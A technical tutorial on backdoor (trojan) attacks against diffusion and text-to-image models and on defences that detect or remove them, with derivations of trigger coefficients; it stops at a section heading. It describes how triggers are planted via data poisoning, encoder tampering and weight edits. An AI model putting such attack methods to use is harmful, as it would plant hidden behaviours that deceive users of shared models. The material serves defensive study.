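# Finding and removing backdoors (trojans) in diffusion and text-to-image models

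## How diffusion models make images and how a backdoor gets into them

A backdoor, or trojan, is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a machine-learning model. It appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and on all other inputs the model works as users expect. Much of the early research concerned image classifiers. There the attacker adds a small patch to some training photographs and relabels them as one chosen class, and the trained model then assigns every photograph with the patch to that class. An image generator has no classes, so the attacker can make the model produce almost anything a picture can show when the trigger is present. This chosen output, called the target, could be one fixed image, a logo in the corner, or a cat when the user asked for a dog.

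Diffusion models make a picture by starting with an array of random noise and removing the noise step by step. Most attack and defence papers use Stable Diffusion, an openly released text-to-image model. The first backdoor attacks on diffusion models appeared between November 2022 and March 2023. They took two forms because a text-to-image model has two inputs, the prompt (the user's written description) and the starting noise. A trigger can be in either input, and its location strongly affects who can activate it and how a defender might find it.

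### From noise to a picture

Training begins by spoiling pictures. Take an image x_0 and add a little Gaussian noise to it, then a little more, for T steps (often 1,000). Nobody has to run the steps one by one, because the result after any number of them has a closed form, which Truong, Dang and Le (2024), in *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, derive as follows:

x_t = √ᾱ_t·x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t)·ε

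Here ε is an array of independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The schedule sets a number α_t between 0 and 1 for each step, and ᾱ_t is the product of all the α's up to step t. That product starts near 1 and falls almost to 0, so x_t starts close to the original picture and ends as nearly pure noise. When ᾱ_t is 0.25, for example, the picture has weight 0.5 and the noise has weight 0.87.

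The denoising network, often a U-Net (a network that shrinks its input and then expands it back to the original size), receives x_t and the step number t and predicts the noise ε. Training minimises the squared error ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖², averaged over images, steps and noise draws, where θ stands for the network's weights. The output is an array of predicted noise the same size as x_t, not a label.

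To make a new picture, a procedure known as the sampler draws fresh starting noise x_T and works backwards:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ(x_t, t)) + σ_t·z

Each step subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, rescales the rest and adds a small amount of new noise z, whose size σ_t the schedule also fixes. This is the original sampler, DDPM (denoising diffusion probabilistic model). It makes a thousand network calls per picture, which is slow, so most users prefer a faster sampler. DDIM (denoising diffusion implicit model) uses the predicted noise to estimate the finished picture, then moves that estimate back to an earlier noise level, and it can skip many steps. In its usual form it adds no new noise, so the starting noise alone determines the picture. The choice of sampler also matters for backdoors.

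### How a prompt steers the picture

*Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) divides Stable Diffusion into three main parts. An autoencoder compresses images into smaller arrays called latents and turns latents back into images, so all the denoising happens on latents. A text encoder turns the prompt into vectors. The denoising network predicts the noise in the latent, using those vectors as an additional input.

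The text encoder comes from CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces one vector for each. Two characters that look the same can have different codes and so become different tokens, and several attacks use this.

The text vectors enter the denoising network through its cross-attention layers. Each layer computes a query vector q_i for every region i of the image, and a key vector k_j and a value vector v_j for every token j. The weight of token j in region i is the softmax, over all tokens, of q_i·k_j/√d, where d is the dimension of the query and key vectors. Region i receives the sum of the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. A token's weights over all regions form a grid called its cross-attention map. In a clean model, the map for "dog" is usually bright where the dog will be.

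At each step the sampler also compares the prediction with the prompt against a prediction with an empty prompt ∅, and exaggerates the difference:

ε̃ = ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅) + s·(ε_θ(z_t, t, c) − ε_θ(z_t, t, ∅))

In this formula, z_t is the noisy latent, c is the encoded prompt, and s is a guidance scale of at least 1. Raising s makes the picture follow the prompt more closely. It also amplifies whatever a trigger in the prompt contributes through c.

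### Triggers in the starting noise

An unmodified sampler starts from noise whose mean is zero. An attacker who uses a noise trigger starts it from noise whose mean is a pattern r, such as a grey box or a pair of spectacles. For this to have any effect the network must have learned, during training, a second path from noise to picture, along which the shifted noise leads to the target. Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *TERD*, a defence paper, write the noisy images on that second path in one general form:

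x_t = a(t)·x_0 + b(t)·ε + c(t)·r

Now x_0 is the target and r is the trigger. The weight c(t) rises from 0 at the clean end of the path to 1 at the noisy end. The term c(t)·r, called the distribution shift, moves the mean of the noisy images at each step. The whole trigger is present at the noisy end, so adding r to the starting noise activates the backdoor. None of it remains at the clean end, so the target comes out without the trigger. A defender can work out a(t) and b(t) from the model's noise schedule, but the attacker chooses c(t) and keeps it secret.

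Three attacks have served as the standard test cases for defences. Chou, Chen and Ho introduced BadDiffusion in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?* Its trigger is added to the starting noise, and the sampler is unchanged. In one demonstration, a model trained on celebrity faces produced ordinary faces from ordinary noise, but the same picture of a cat whenever the noise contained a pair of glasses. Poisoning 5% of the training data was enough. *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) allows the trigger to be either a faint pattern across the whole noise array or a patch in one corner. The target can be a class the model already draws, a class from outside its training data, or a single picture. TrojDiff needs its own sampler, so an attacker must control the sampling code as well as the noise to trigger the backdoor.

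*VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), by the same three researchers as BadDiffusion, removes most of these restrictions. They found that BadDiffusion fails with deterministic samplers such as DDIM because these need a different amount of the trigger in the network's output. They derived the right amount for both deterministic and random samplers, and extended the attack to models with quite different noise schedules. The coefficient that sets this amount becomes important when a defender tries to recover the trigger.

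| Attack | Weight on the target, a | Weight on the noise, b | Weight on the trigger, c | Sampler that sets it off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1−ᾱ_t) | 1−√ᾱ_t | Ordinary DDPM |
| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ·√(1−ᾱ_t) | √(1−ᾱ_t) | The attacker's version of DDPM or DDIM |
| VillanDiffusion | α̂(t), from the model's schedule | β̂(t), from the model's schedule | ρ̂(t), set by the attacker | Many unmodified samplers |

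The γ in TrojDiff's row is a blending factor between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ means that the trigger makes up more of the starting array. In the column for c, BadDiffusion and TrojDiff begin and end at the same values but differ in between. Early in the noising, when ᾱ_t is still 0.81, the trigger has weight 0.10 in BadDiffusion and 0.44 in TrojDiff. A defender who assumes one method's curve when the attacker used the other is fitting the wrong equation over much of the noising process.

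### Triggers in the prompt

Setting off a noise trigger requires control of the starting noise, or of the starting image in a task such as inpainting, where the model fills in a missing region. A trigger in the prompt only needs text, and it is easy to miss. *Backdoor Sentinel*, a 2026 defence paper, lists examples including a zero-width space (invisible on screen), the harmless sentence "I like this photo." and the nonsense word "migmnekko". The attacks differ mainly in which part of the model the attacker alters.

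Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022), in *Rickrolling the Artist*, altered only the text encoder. When a prompt contains the trigger, such as a Cyrillic "o" in place of a Latin one, the encoder produces the vectors for a different description, or for the same description with an attribute added. The denoising network is clean and works correctly, but it receives the wrong vectors. Planting one backdoor took less than two minutes.

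BadT2I, an attack by Zhai and colleagues, plants the backdoor in the denoising network and leaves the text encoder unchanged. The network can learn to associate meanings as well as specific words. For example, a model with a dog-to-cat backdoor drew a kitten for "puppy", a word absent from the backdoor training. VillanDiffusion, by Chou and colleagues, also leaves the text encoder unchanged and puts the backdoor in the denoising network. In its caption version, a phrase in the prompt makes the model produce a fixed image.

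EvilEdit needs no training images. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, that it writes the link between trigger and target directly into the weights of the cross-attention layers, and that this took under 20 seconds on their machines.

Personalisation can also introduce a backdoor. Methods such as Textual Inversion and DreamBooth teach a model a new concept, such as the user's own dog, from a few photographs. *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Huang, Juefei-Xu et al., 2023) shows that the same procedure plants a backdoor when the photographs do not match their caption, so that "beautiful car" produces a particular Chow Chow. Textual Inversion adds a new entry to the text encoder's dictionary, and the backdoor activates only when the prompt contains that entry. DreamBooth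 changes the denoising network, where the old meaning of the words competes with the new one, and the backdoor activates only some of the time.

| Attack | Part altered | Example of a trigger | What the trigger produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling the Artist | Text encoder | Cyrillic "o" | The image of another prompt, or an added attribute |
| BadT2I | Denoising network | Zero-width space | A patch, another object or another style |
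| VillanDiffusion, caption version | Denoising network | "latte coffee" | A fixed image |
| EvilEdit | Cross-attention weights | "beautiful dog" | A zebra in place of the dog |
| Personalisation | Encoder dictionary or denoising network | "beautiful car" | One particular object |

For inspection, these families can be grouped by whether they attack the text encoder or the U-Net. *PEPPER* (2025), another defence paper, places Textual Inversion in the first group and EvilEdit in the second. A defender who examines only one component will miss attacks on the other, such as EvilEdit in the U-Net or Rickrolling the Artist in the text encoder.

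### What the attacker can make the model produce

Lin and colleagues sort the targets into five types. In the fixed-image type, the trigger makes the model output one picture that the attacker chose in advance. In the patch type, the picture follows the prompt but has a set pattern stamped on it, either in one corner or faintly over the whole picture. The trigger can also add an object the user didn't ask for, such as a zebra beside the requested dog, or replace an object in the prompt with a different one. In the last type, it changes the picture's style, for example to black and white, but keeps the content.

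Some attacks don't fit neatly into these categories. Lin and colleagues put TrojDiff under fixed images, but it can also target a whole class of varied images, which a detector could miss if it expects triggered outputs to resemble one another. They put one version of Rickrolling the Artist under replaced objects, although it discards the entire prompt.

The types also differ in how much of the model's normal behaviour the trigger disturbs. Zhai and colleagues plotted the trigger's cross-attention map for each of their three targets. When the target was a patch, attention was concentrated on the corner where the patch appeared. When a dog was turned into a cat, it was concentrated on the nose, whiskers and ears, the features that distinguish the two animals. When the style changed, it spread over the whole picture. A backdoor that produces a fixed image overrides the entire prompt, which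 gives a defender a lot to notice, whereas one that replaces an object changes only that object and the model still follows the rest of the prompt.

### How researchers measure attacks and defences

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs that yield the attacker's target. For a classifier, this is a simple count. For an image generator, a person or a model has to decide whether each picture shows the target, and Struppek and colleagues doubted that a single rate could describe the result at all. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each type of backdoor, while others use ready-made image classifiers or ask a multimodal language model. These methods can give very different results. In BackdoorDM, EvilEdit's ASR was 37.1% according to an image classifier and 61.1% according to GPT-4o. Success rates from different papers are therefore hard to compare unless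 they were measured the same way. Where the target is a fixed image or patch, researchers can instead report the pixel-by-pixel mean squared error (MSE) between the output and the target.

The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of real ones. A standard image-recognition network turns every image into a vector of features. If the real vectors have mean μ_r and covariance Σ_r, and the generated ones μ_g and Σ_g, then

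FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r·Σ_g)^½)

A lower FID is better. Researchers in this field mostly use FID to check that a model still generates good images from clean inputs after an attack or repair. FID describes a collection of images, so it can't show whether a particular image is suspicious.

The CLIP score is the cosine similarity between the vectors that CLIP assigns to an image and a text. When researchers score triggered images, a high score against the target text means that the backdoor works, and a low score against the original prompt means that the image does not match the user's request.

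Detectors need measures of their own. The true positive rate is the share of backdoored models, or of triggered inputs, that a detector flags; the false positive rate is the share of clean ones that it flags by mistake. Some papers give the true negative rate instead, which is one minus the false positive rate. Precision is the share of all flagged cases that deserve the flag, and F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the true positive rate. In terms of true positives TP, false positives FP and false negatives FN,

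F1 = 2·TP / (2·TP + FP + FN)

F1 depends heavily on how common triggers are in the test. Suppose a prompt detector has a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5%. On 10,000 test prompts, half of which contain a trigger, its F1 is 0.92. In a service where ten of 10,000 prompts contain a trigger, the same detector catches nine and raises about 500 false alarms, so its F1 falls to roughly 0.03.

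### Who is exposed

Most organisations can't train a large text-to-image model from scratch, so they start from somebody else's. Zhai and colleagues describe two situations an attacker can exploit. A firm may hand training to an outside company or an untrustworthy cloud platform, or it may download a released model and fine-tune it briefly on its own data. Fine-tuning offers little protection. A patch backdoor that Zhai and colleagues planted in Stable Diffusion still worked after 10,000 further steps of ordinary fine-tuning.

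Smaller components carry the same risk. Struppek and colleagues point out that developers usually adopt a text encoder without fine-tuning it, and that the same encoder may be used for image search as well as image generation. An attacker can offer a tampered copy at a web address that resembles the original's. Huang and colleagues identify a similar risk in the personalised models that people share on open platforms. Backdoors can also enter through collected training data. Lin and colleagues describe a poisoning attack, BiBadDiff, that only mislabels part of the training set.

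Either an attacker or an unwitting user can set off the trigger. A user may type a common phrase that happens to be a trigger, or run a prompt through a writing aid that swaps in a look-alike character that acts as one. An attacker who is a customer of the service may use the trigger to get pictures that its filters would otherwise block. Some backdoors are planted without hostile intent. Model owners can use one as a watermark to prove that a copy is theirs, though anyone vetting the copy would still find a hidden behaviour in it.

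A user who downloads a model is most likely to check it by computing its FID, but this is a weak test for backdoors. In the scenario Chou and colleagues describe, the user accepts the model if its FID is as good as the publisher claimed. Zhai and colleagues measured an FID of 12.97 for clean Stable Diffusion and between 12.75 and 13.44 for the eight backdoored versions they built, so this test would have given a user little reason to reject any of the eight.

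## Why defences built on class labels fail, and choosing what to test instead

A backdoored generator can pass an FID check, so vetting one requires a test for the backdoor itself. Researchers had several defences for image classifiers before anyone attacked a diffusion model. Neural Cleanse examines a whole model, STRIP screens its inputs one by one, and fine-pruning repairs its weights. Each relies at some step on a classifier's short, fixed list of classes, which an image generator doesn't have.

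### Neural Cleanse on a classifier

*Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is based on how a trigger changes a classifier. If a small sticker makes the classifier label every photograph as class A, then changing a few pixels is enough to turn an image from any other class into an A. Getting the classifier to assign a class that the attacker left alone takes a much larger change. The method assumes that the defender has the model's weights, some correctly labelled clean images and the computing power to run an optimisation, but knows nothing about the trigger.

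For one candidate label y_t, the method searches for a pattern Δ (an array of colours the size of the image) and a mask m, which gives every pixel a number between 0 and 1. It mixes the two into a clean image x:

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the pixel, and where it is 0 the pixel stays as it was. Over a set of clean images, the search then minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

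Here f is the classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when f gives y_t a high probability. |m| is the sum of the mask's values, which is roughly the number of pixels the pattern covers. Wang and colleagues adjust the weight λ during the search so that the final pattern makes f classify more than 99% of the clean images as y_t. They repeat the search for every label, which gives one pattern size per label.

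The last step is to look for a label whose pattern is abnormally small. The pattern sizes below, for a handwritten-digit classifier with ten labels, are invented for illustration.

| Label | Pattern size (pixels) | Distance from the median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92 | 6 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 62 | 24 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 105 | 19 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 84 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 21 | 65 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 88 | 2 | 0.10 |
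| 6 | 97 | 11 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 70 | 16 | 0.80 |
| 8 | 118 | 32 | 1.60 |
| 9 | 78 | 8 | 0.40 |

The two middle sizes are 84 and 88, so the median is 86. The median of the ten distances from 86, called the median absolute deviation, is 13.5. Multiplying it by 1.4826 gives 20.0, which is comparable to a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 20.0. Wang and colleagues flag a label if its index exceeds 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median, so label 4 is flagged. Using the mean and standard deviation instead would have given label 4 a weaker score of about 2.4, because one extreme value pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the standard deviation.

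The test can also miss a backdoor. If the attacker in this example had used a larger trigger and the search had returned 60 pixels for label 4, that label's index would be 1.3 and the model would pass.

Wang and colleagues tried the test on six backdoored classifiers, and all six had an index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The recovered patterns worked as triggers on more than 97.5% of images. In a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, however, the method also flagged 23 labels that had no backdoor, and the full search took 5.2 hours. On a traffic-sign model with 32-by-32 images, the method missed white-square triggers larger than 14 by 14 pixels. It also missed backdoors when more than eight of the 43 labels had them, since a small pattern is no longer unusual when many labels have one. If a trigger works only on images from certain classes, the defender has to search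 over pairs of source and target labels, which can multiply the computation by the number of labels.

### The same procedure on an image generator

The search can't start on a generator because its loss needs a y_t. The attacker's target would have to replace the label, and the defender doesn't know that target. Trying candidates one by one is hopeless. A 32 by 32 colour picture holds 3,072 values with 256 levels each, so the number of possible pictures has about 7,400 digits. Most are meaningless, but nobody can list the meaningful ones either. Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, call such a search "nearly infeasible". They add that gradient methods struggle too, because a model may take thousands of denoising steps to turn the starting noise into a picture.

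Suppose some other method did recover a trigger covering 21 pixels. In the digit example, 21 was suspicious only because the other nine labels needed 62 or more. A generator has no class labels to compare in this way, which is one reason An, Chou and colleagues doubt that a test on trigger sizes can work for diffusion models. Their paper, *Elijah*, presents the first framework for detecting and removing backdoors in these models.

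They also reject a classifier test in which the defender stamps the recovered trigger on clean images, measures the share that change label (the attack success rate, or ASR), and flags the model as backdoored if the ASR passes a threshold such as 90%. This test can't be used on a generator because its images have no class labels to change. Researchers who attack a model can measure success by the mean squared error (MSE) between the generated images and the target, as Chou and colleagues do, but only because they chose the target themselves.

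The inputs also differ, because classifier defences expect natural images, whereas a diffusion model receives Gaussian noise, as Mo and colleagues point out. A trigger can make a classifier mislabel a photograph of a stop sign, but no picture is the correct output for a given noise array. Prompts are also difficult because they consist of discrete tokens, so a mask cannot blend 30% of one word into another.

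A defender might get labels by running the generated pictures through an ordinary image classifier. This could expose some backdoors, such as one that always produces the same cat. It would miss targets outside the classifier's classes, as well as an added logo or a change to black and white, since the classifier would still label a dog with a logo as a dog. Source-specific triggers remain a problem. A backdoor that turns dogs into cats works only when the prompt asks for a dog, and a generator has no finite list of source and target pairs to search. Lin and colleagues also say that classifier defences do not apply directly because backdoor targets are more diverse in generators and the two kinds of model differ.

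Defenders can still use one part of Neural Cleanse, trigger inversion, which searches for an input pattern that makes the model behave abnormally, but they need a definition of "abnormally" that doesn't depend on class labels.

### STRIP and fine-pruning

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *STRIP*, screen inputs while the classifier is in use. They blend the incoming image with N other images, one at a time, and look at the class probabilities y_i that the model gives to each blend. The entropy of one prediction over M classes is

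H = −Σ y_i·log₂ y_i

and the score of the input is the average of H over its N blends. Mixing a handwritten 8 with a 5 or a 3 usually leaves a classifier unsure or changes its answer, so the entropy is high. If the 8 carries a trigger for class 7, the model keeps answering 7 with confidence, and the entropy falls to nearly zero.

Gao and colleagues set the cutoff using only clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean images had a mean entropy of 0.97 with a standard deviation of 0.30. Fitting a normal distribution to these scores put the cutoff at 0.28, where 1% of clean images would fall below it. No triggered image in that test scored above the cutoff. The weakest result was on handwritten digits, where 1.85% of triggered images went undetected at the same false positive rate. Gao and colleagues concede that a trigger that works only on certain source classes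 may evade the method.

STRIP's formula needs class probabilities, which a diffusion model does not produce. The test would also be slow on a generator. On a traffic-sign classifier, ten blends were enough and took about 6 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for the original prediction. On a generator, ten extra tests mean ten extra pictures, each requiring many calls to the network. Still, the observation behind STRIP, that a trigger still controls the output however much the rest of the input changes, does not depend on classes. Gao and colleagues suggested a version for text classifiers that replaces random words and checks whether the prediction stays the same. Some detectors for text-to-image models now do something similar with prompts.

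*Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018) describes a way to repair a backdoored classifier. The defender runs clean images through the classifier and records how strongly each neuron in its last convolutional layer responds. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on the clean images drops below a chosen level, and briefly retrains the smaller network on clean data. The reasoning is that backdoors tend to use neurons that clean images leave dormant. Retraining alone can't reach these neurons, because gradient descent changes only the weights of neurons that some training input activates. In a speech-recognition model, retraining alone lowered the attack success rate from 77% to 43.5%, whereas fine-pruning lowered it to 2%. Across all experiments, clean accuracy fell by at most 0.2 percentage points.

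Liu and colleagues also built an attack against pruning, the first step of their defence. The attacker trains the backdoor into the same neurons that handle clean images, so pruning removes only decoy neurons. The retraining step then removes the backdoor, because clean images now activate the neurons that hold it.

Pruning dormant neurons has two problems on a diffusion model. The pruning stops when classification accuracy falls, but a generator has no classification accuracy. FID could replace it, but each measurement requires thousands of generated images. It is also unclear which neurons count as dormant, because the same network handles every noise level, from pure noise to an almost finished image, and a neuron that is inactive at one level may be active at another.

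The experimental evidence concerns adversarial neuron pruning (ANP), a relative of fine-pruning that looks for neurons that react strongly to adversarial perturbation. Chou and colleagues applied its central idea to their own backdoored models by perturbing the weights and checking whether the model collapsed to its target, as a backdoored classifier should. The outcome depended heavily on the learning rate. Raising it from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the MSE to the target explode, and they acknowledge that this instability may have made their version of the defence ineffective.

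*Watch the Watcher! Backdoor Attacks on Security-Enhancing Diffusion Models* (2024) reports a more telling test. Its diffusion models clean up images before a classifier sees them, so accuracy can be measured, and the defender had the entire clean dataset. ANP weakened the backdoor, but at a setting that pushed the ASR below 20%, clean accuracy fell below 25%. The paper attributes this to the backdoor and the normal denoising process sharing the same neurons. If that is right, a backdoored diffusion model develops this overlap on its own, whereas an attacker has to engineer it in a classifier. These results cover one pruning method and two attacks, so they do not rule out every repair by pruning.

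### Signals that need no label

Defences for image generators look for other signs that something unusual is happening. Four have proved useful, and they suit different kinds of trigger.

Noise triggers can leave a shift in the predicted noise. In BadDiffusion, the attacker trains the network to return the ordinary noise plus a multiple of the trigger whenever the trigger is present. Averaging the output over many random starting arrays cancels the ordinary noise and leaves the multiple of the trigger, so a defender can search for an input pattern that reappears in the output. An and colleagues built Elijah on this idea. Mo and colleagues show that the multiple differs between attacks and is zero in TrojDiff, and they designed TERD to avoid this problem. The defender must still check that a pattern found this way behaves like a trigger.

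The closest equivalent to STRIP is checking whether a model's outputs agree. A clean model draws different pictures from different starting noise, but a model with a fixed-image backdoor draws the same picture whenever the trigger is present. UFID, a detector described in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026), applies the same test to prompts by altering the prompt and measuring how much the pictures vary. The signal is strong for fixed images but much weaker for other targets. A model backdoored to swap dogs for cats still draws many different cats, and TrojDiff's targets can also vary.

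A defender who can see inside the model may find the trigger's influence in its attention and activations. A trigger word or character tends to produce similar cross-attention maps across prompts because it has the same effect each time. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) proposes a detector that scales the cross-attention and examines how the model responds. The defender needs access to the model's parameters and internal responses and a small set of harmless prompts, but doesn't need to know the trigger, the target or the training data. Truong and Le note that detectors which study text encoders and attention layers do not protect against triggers in the starting noise.

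The last signal is a mismatch between the prompt and the picture, such as a cat when the user asked for a dog. A defender can check for it with only the prompt and the finished image, and *BlackMirror* (2026) bases a detector on it. Clean models also produce mismatches, so one wrong picture proves little, and the detector has to distinguish consistent deviations from ordinary mistakes. A backdoor that only changes the style may be hard to catch this way when the prompt doesn't mention a style.

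### Choosing a test

The defender first has to decide where a trigger could enter. A company that generates the starting noise in its own code and accepts only prompts can start by testing prompts. If customers may supply their own noise, or images for inpainting, noise triggers matter as well. Purifying the text encoder does nothing against BadT2I or EvilEdit, so Mo and colleagues are too quick to set prompt triggers aside because encoder purification or human inspection easily deals with them.

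The choice of test also depends on the defender's access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the model's weights and internal values, which are needed to recover a noise trigger or inspect attention. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and look at the finished images, as a customer of someone else's service does. This rules out most tests of the model as a whole (model-level detection) and leaves mainly tests of individual inputs (input-level detection). Truong and Le criticise UFID and another detector, DisDet, for assuming that the defender already has candidate triggers to try. This criticism applies to someone vetting a model before release, but matters less to a service that screens each request as it arrives.

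Other models can help set the cutoff. An and colleagues consider a defender who has clean models and models backdoored by a different attack from the suspected one. This defender can train a small classifier to tell the two groups apart, using labels for whole models ("clean" or "backdoored") instead of pictures. A defender with only clean models can choose a cutoff that would flag, say, 5% of them. A defender with neither can still compare a recovered trigger with ordinary Gaussian noise, whose distribution is known. Prompt tests usually need ordinary prompts for calibration instead of reference models.

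| Where the trigger may be | Defender's access | Reference models | Kinds of test available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting noise | White-box | Clean and known-backdoored | Recover a candidate trigger from the shift in predicted noise, generate pictures with it, and judge them with a classifier trained on the reference models |
| Starting noise | White-box | Clean only | Recover a candidate trigger and judge its pictures against a cutoff set on the clean models |
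| Starting noise | White-box | None | Recover a candidate trigger, compare it with ordinary noise, and check whether its pictures agree |
| Starting noise | Black-box, with control of the noise | Not essential | Check agreement among outputs for noise inputs already under suspicion |
| Prompt | White-box | Not essential; a small set of harmless prompts | Check attention and activation patterns for each prompt, along with the black-box prompt tests |
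| Prompt | Black-box | Not essential | Check agreement among outputs when the prompt changes, and mismatch between prompt and picture |
| Unknown | White-box | Any of the above | Run the noise tests on the model before release and the prompt tests on each request |
| Unknown | Black-box | Not essential | Run the black-box prompt tests, and the noise test if the service accepts noise from users |

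## Recovering a trigger hidden in the starting noise

A defender who has a suspect model's weights can run its denoising network on any noise array and compute the gradient of the output with respect to the input. Trigger inversion uses these gradients to search for an array that produces the distribution shift expected from a trigger. The search returns an array whether or not the model has a backdoor, so the result is only a candidate trigger.

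### Elijah's search at the first denoising step

An and colleagues reason that a backdoored network must pass the distribution shift on at every step, since the backdoor would otherwise lose its hold partway through. They write the condition for a candidate trigger τ as

E[M(x_t + λ_t·τ, t)] − E[M(x_t, t)] = λ_{t−1}·τ

Here M is the denoising network, x_t is a noisy image on the ordinary path, λ_t is the size of the shift at step t, and E is an average over random noise.

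Testing this at every step would mean running the sampler over and over to obtain the noisy images. An and colleagues therefore use only step T, where denoising begins. The input there is ordinary starting noise ε, and λ_T is 1 because the whole trigger is present. The second average disappears too, since a network that predicts standard Gaussian noise gives outputs that average to zero. The search then minimises

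‖E[M(ε + τ, T)] − λ·τ‖

where λ is a single number that the defender has to supply.

Averaging more outputs cancels more of the ordinary noise, which has a standard deviation of about 1 in each value of a single output. Averaging 100 outputs reduces this to about 0.1, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 0.22. An and colleagues used 100 noise arrays per update for 32-by-32 images but only 20 for 256-by-256 images, because the GPU ran out of memory. The search starts from random values between 0 and 1 and takes very little compute, with 100 updates on most pixel-space models and ten on latent diffusion models.

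An all-zero τ also brings this loss close to zero, because with no shift in the input the outputs average to zero, and λ·τ is zero as well. The formula doesn't rule out this answer, so the search depends on its starting point to find a more useful one.

To set λ, An and colleagues tried values from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on a subset of their models and kept 0.5, which gave the best detection results. They don't derive this value, and later papers criticise the choice as a guess.

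### What the coefficient should be

For BadDiffusion, the right value follows from the attack's own equations. On its backdoored path, each noising step adds a little of the trigger r along with the noise:

x_t = √α_t·x_{t−1} + (1−√α_t)·r + √(1−α_t)·ε

Chou and colleagues reverse this step and find that, given x_t and the target, the mean of the previous image is

(1/√α_t)·(x_t − (1−√α_t)·r − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε)

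where ε is now the total noise in x_t. The unmodified sampler, which knows nothing about a trigger, computes

(1/√α_t)·(x_t − ((1−α_t)/√(1−ᾱ_t))·ε_θ)

where ε_θ is the network's output. The two expressions agree only if the output contains some of the trigger:

ε_θ = ε + d_t·r, with d_t = (1−√α_t)·√(1−ᾱ_t)/(1−α_t)

Since 1−α_t equals (1−√α_t)(1+√α_t), the coefficient simplifies to

d_t = √(1−ᾱ_t)/(1+√α_t)

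The sign is positive because the sampler subtracts the network's output, including any trigger in it, from the image. Mo and colleagues write the same relation with the opposite sign in their paper on TERD, but the formulas here all use the plus sign.

*PureDiffusion* (Truong and Le, 2024) uses a 1,000-step schedule in which the noise variance added per step, 1−α_t, rises from 0.0001 to 0.02. At the last step, α_T is therefore 0.98 and ᾱ_T is about 0.00004, so the coefficient is 1/(1+0.990), or 0.50. The value that An and colleagues found by trial is correct for BadDiffusion.

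Mo and colleagues give the same formula for d_t but state that it approaches 1 at the last step. They conclude that 0.5 is a compromise between 1 for BadDiffusion and 0 for TrojDiff. The stated limit is wrong for this schedule because the denominator contains α_t, which stays at 0.98. The limit would be 1 if the denominator contained ᾱ_t, which falls almost to zero.

Elijah's notation is also confusing because An and colleagues label the coefficient λ_{T−1}, which suggests that it measures the shift in the next noisy image. That shift is 0.99 in BadDiffusion, but the network predicts noise, and the amount of trigger in the predicted noise is about half as large. The table compares the two quantities on the schedule above.

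| Step t | Weight of the trigger in the noisy image, 1−√ᾱ_t | Weight of the trigger in the network's output, d_t |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (denoising begins) | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 950 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

### Why TrojDiff violates Elijah's assumption

TrojDiff has a coefficient of 0 because, according to Mo and colleagues, it trains the network to predict only the noise ε, even when the input contains the trigger. The attacker's sampler removes the trigger instead.

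In this example, the trigger has the value 0.8 at a single pixel, and the two noise draws there are 1.2 and −0.3. The figures below are for an idealized network that has learned its attack perfectly, and they leave out TrojDiff's blending factor.

| Quantity at the true trigger | BadDiffusion (d = 0.5) | TrojDiff (d = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Output when the noise is 1.2 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Output when the noise is −0.3 | 0.1 | −0.3 |
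| Average output over many draws | 0.4 | 0 |
| Average output minus 0.5 × 0.8 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Output minus noise, for each draw | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0 and 0 |

Elijah's loss is the size of the quantity in the fourth row. At the true trigger, this loss is zero for BadDiffusion, as it should be. For TrojDiff it is half the size of the trigger, so the gradient pushes the search away from the true trigger. Setting λ to 0 would not help, because it would remove the trigger from the right-hand side, and the loss would then only measure how far the average output is from zero.

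In their 2025 extension of PureDiffusion, Truong and Le derive a nonzero coefficient for TrojDiff, whereas Mo and colleagues report zero. With the blending factor γ at 0.6, the value in the TERD experiments, their formula gives 0.20 of the trigger image at the last step. TrojDiff adds only 0.4 of that image to the noise, so this is 0.50 of the actual shift, the same as in BadDiffusion. Truong and Le derive the formula by matching the trigger that the network must remove with the trigger that each noising step adds, which is valid when the attack uses the ordinary sampler. TrojDiff uses a different sampler, so zero is more likely to be right.

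VillanDiffusion's coefficient depends on the attacker's secret schedule, so no fixed number can be correct for every version of the attack.

### How TERD removes the unknown coefficient

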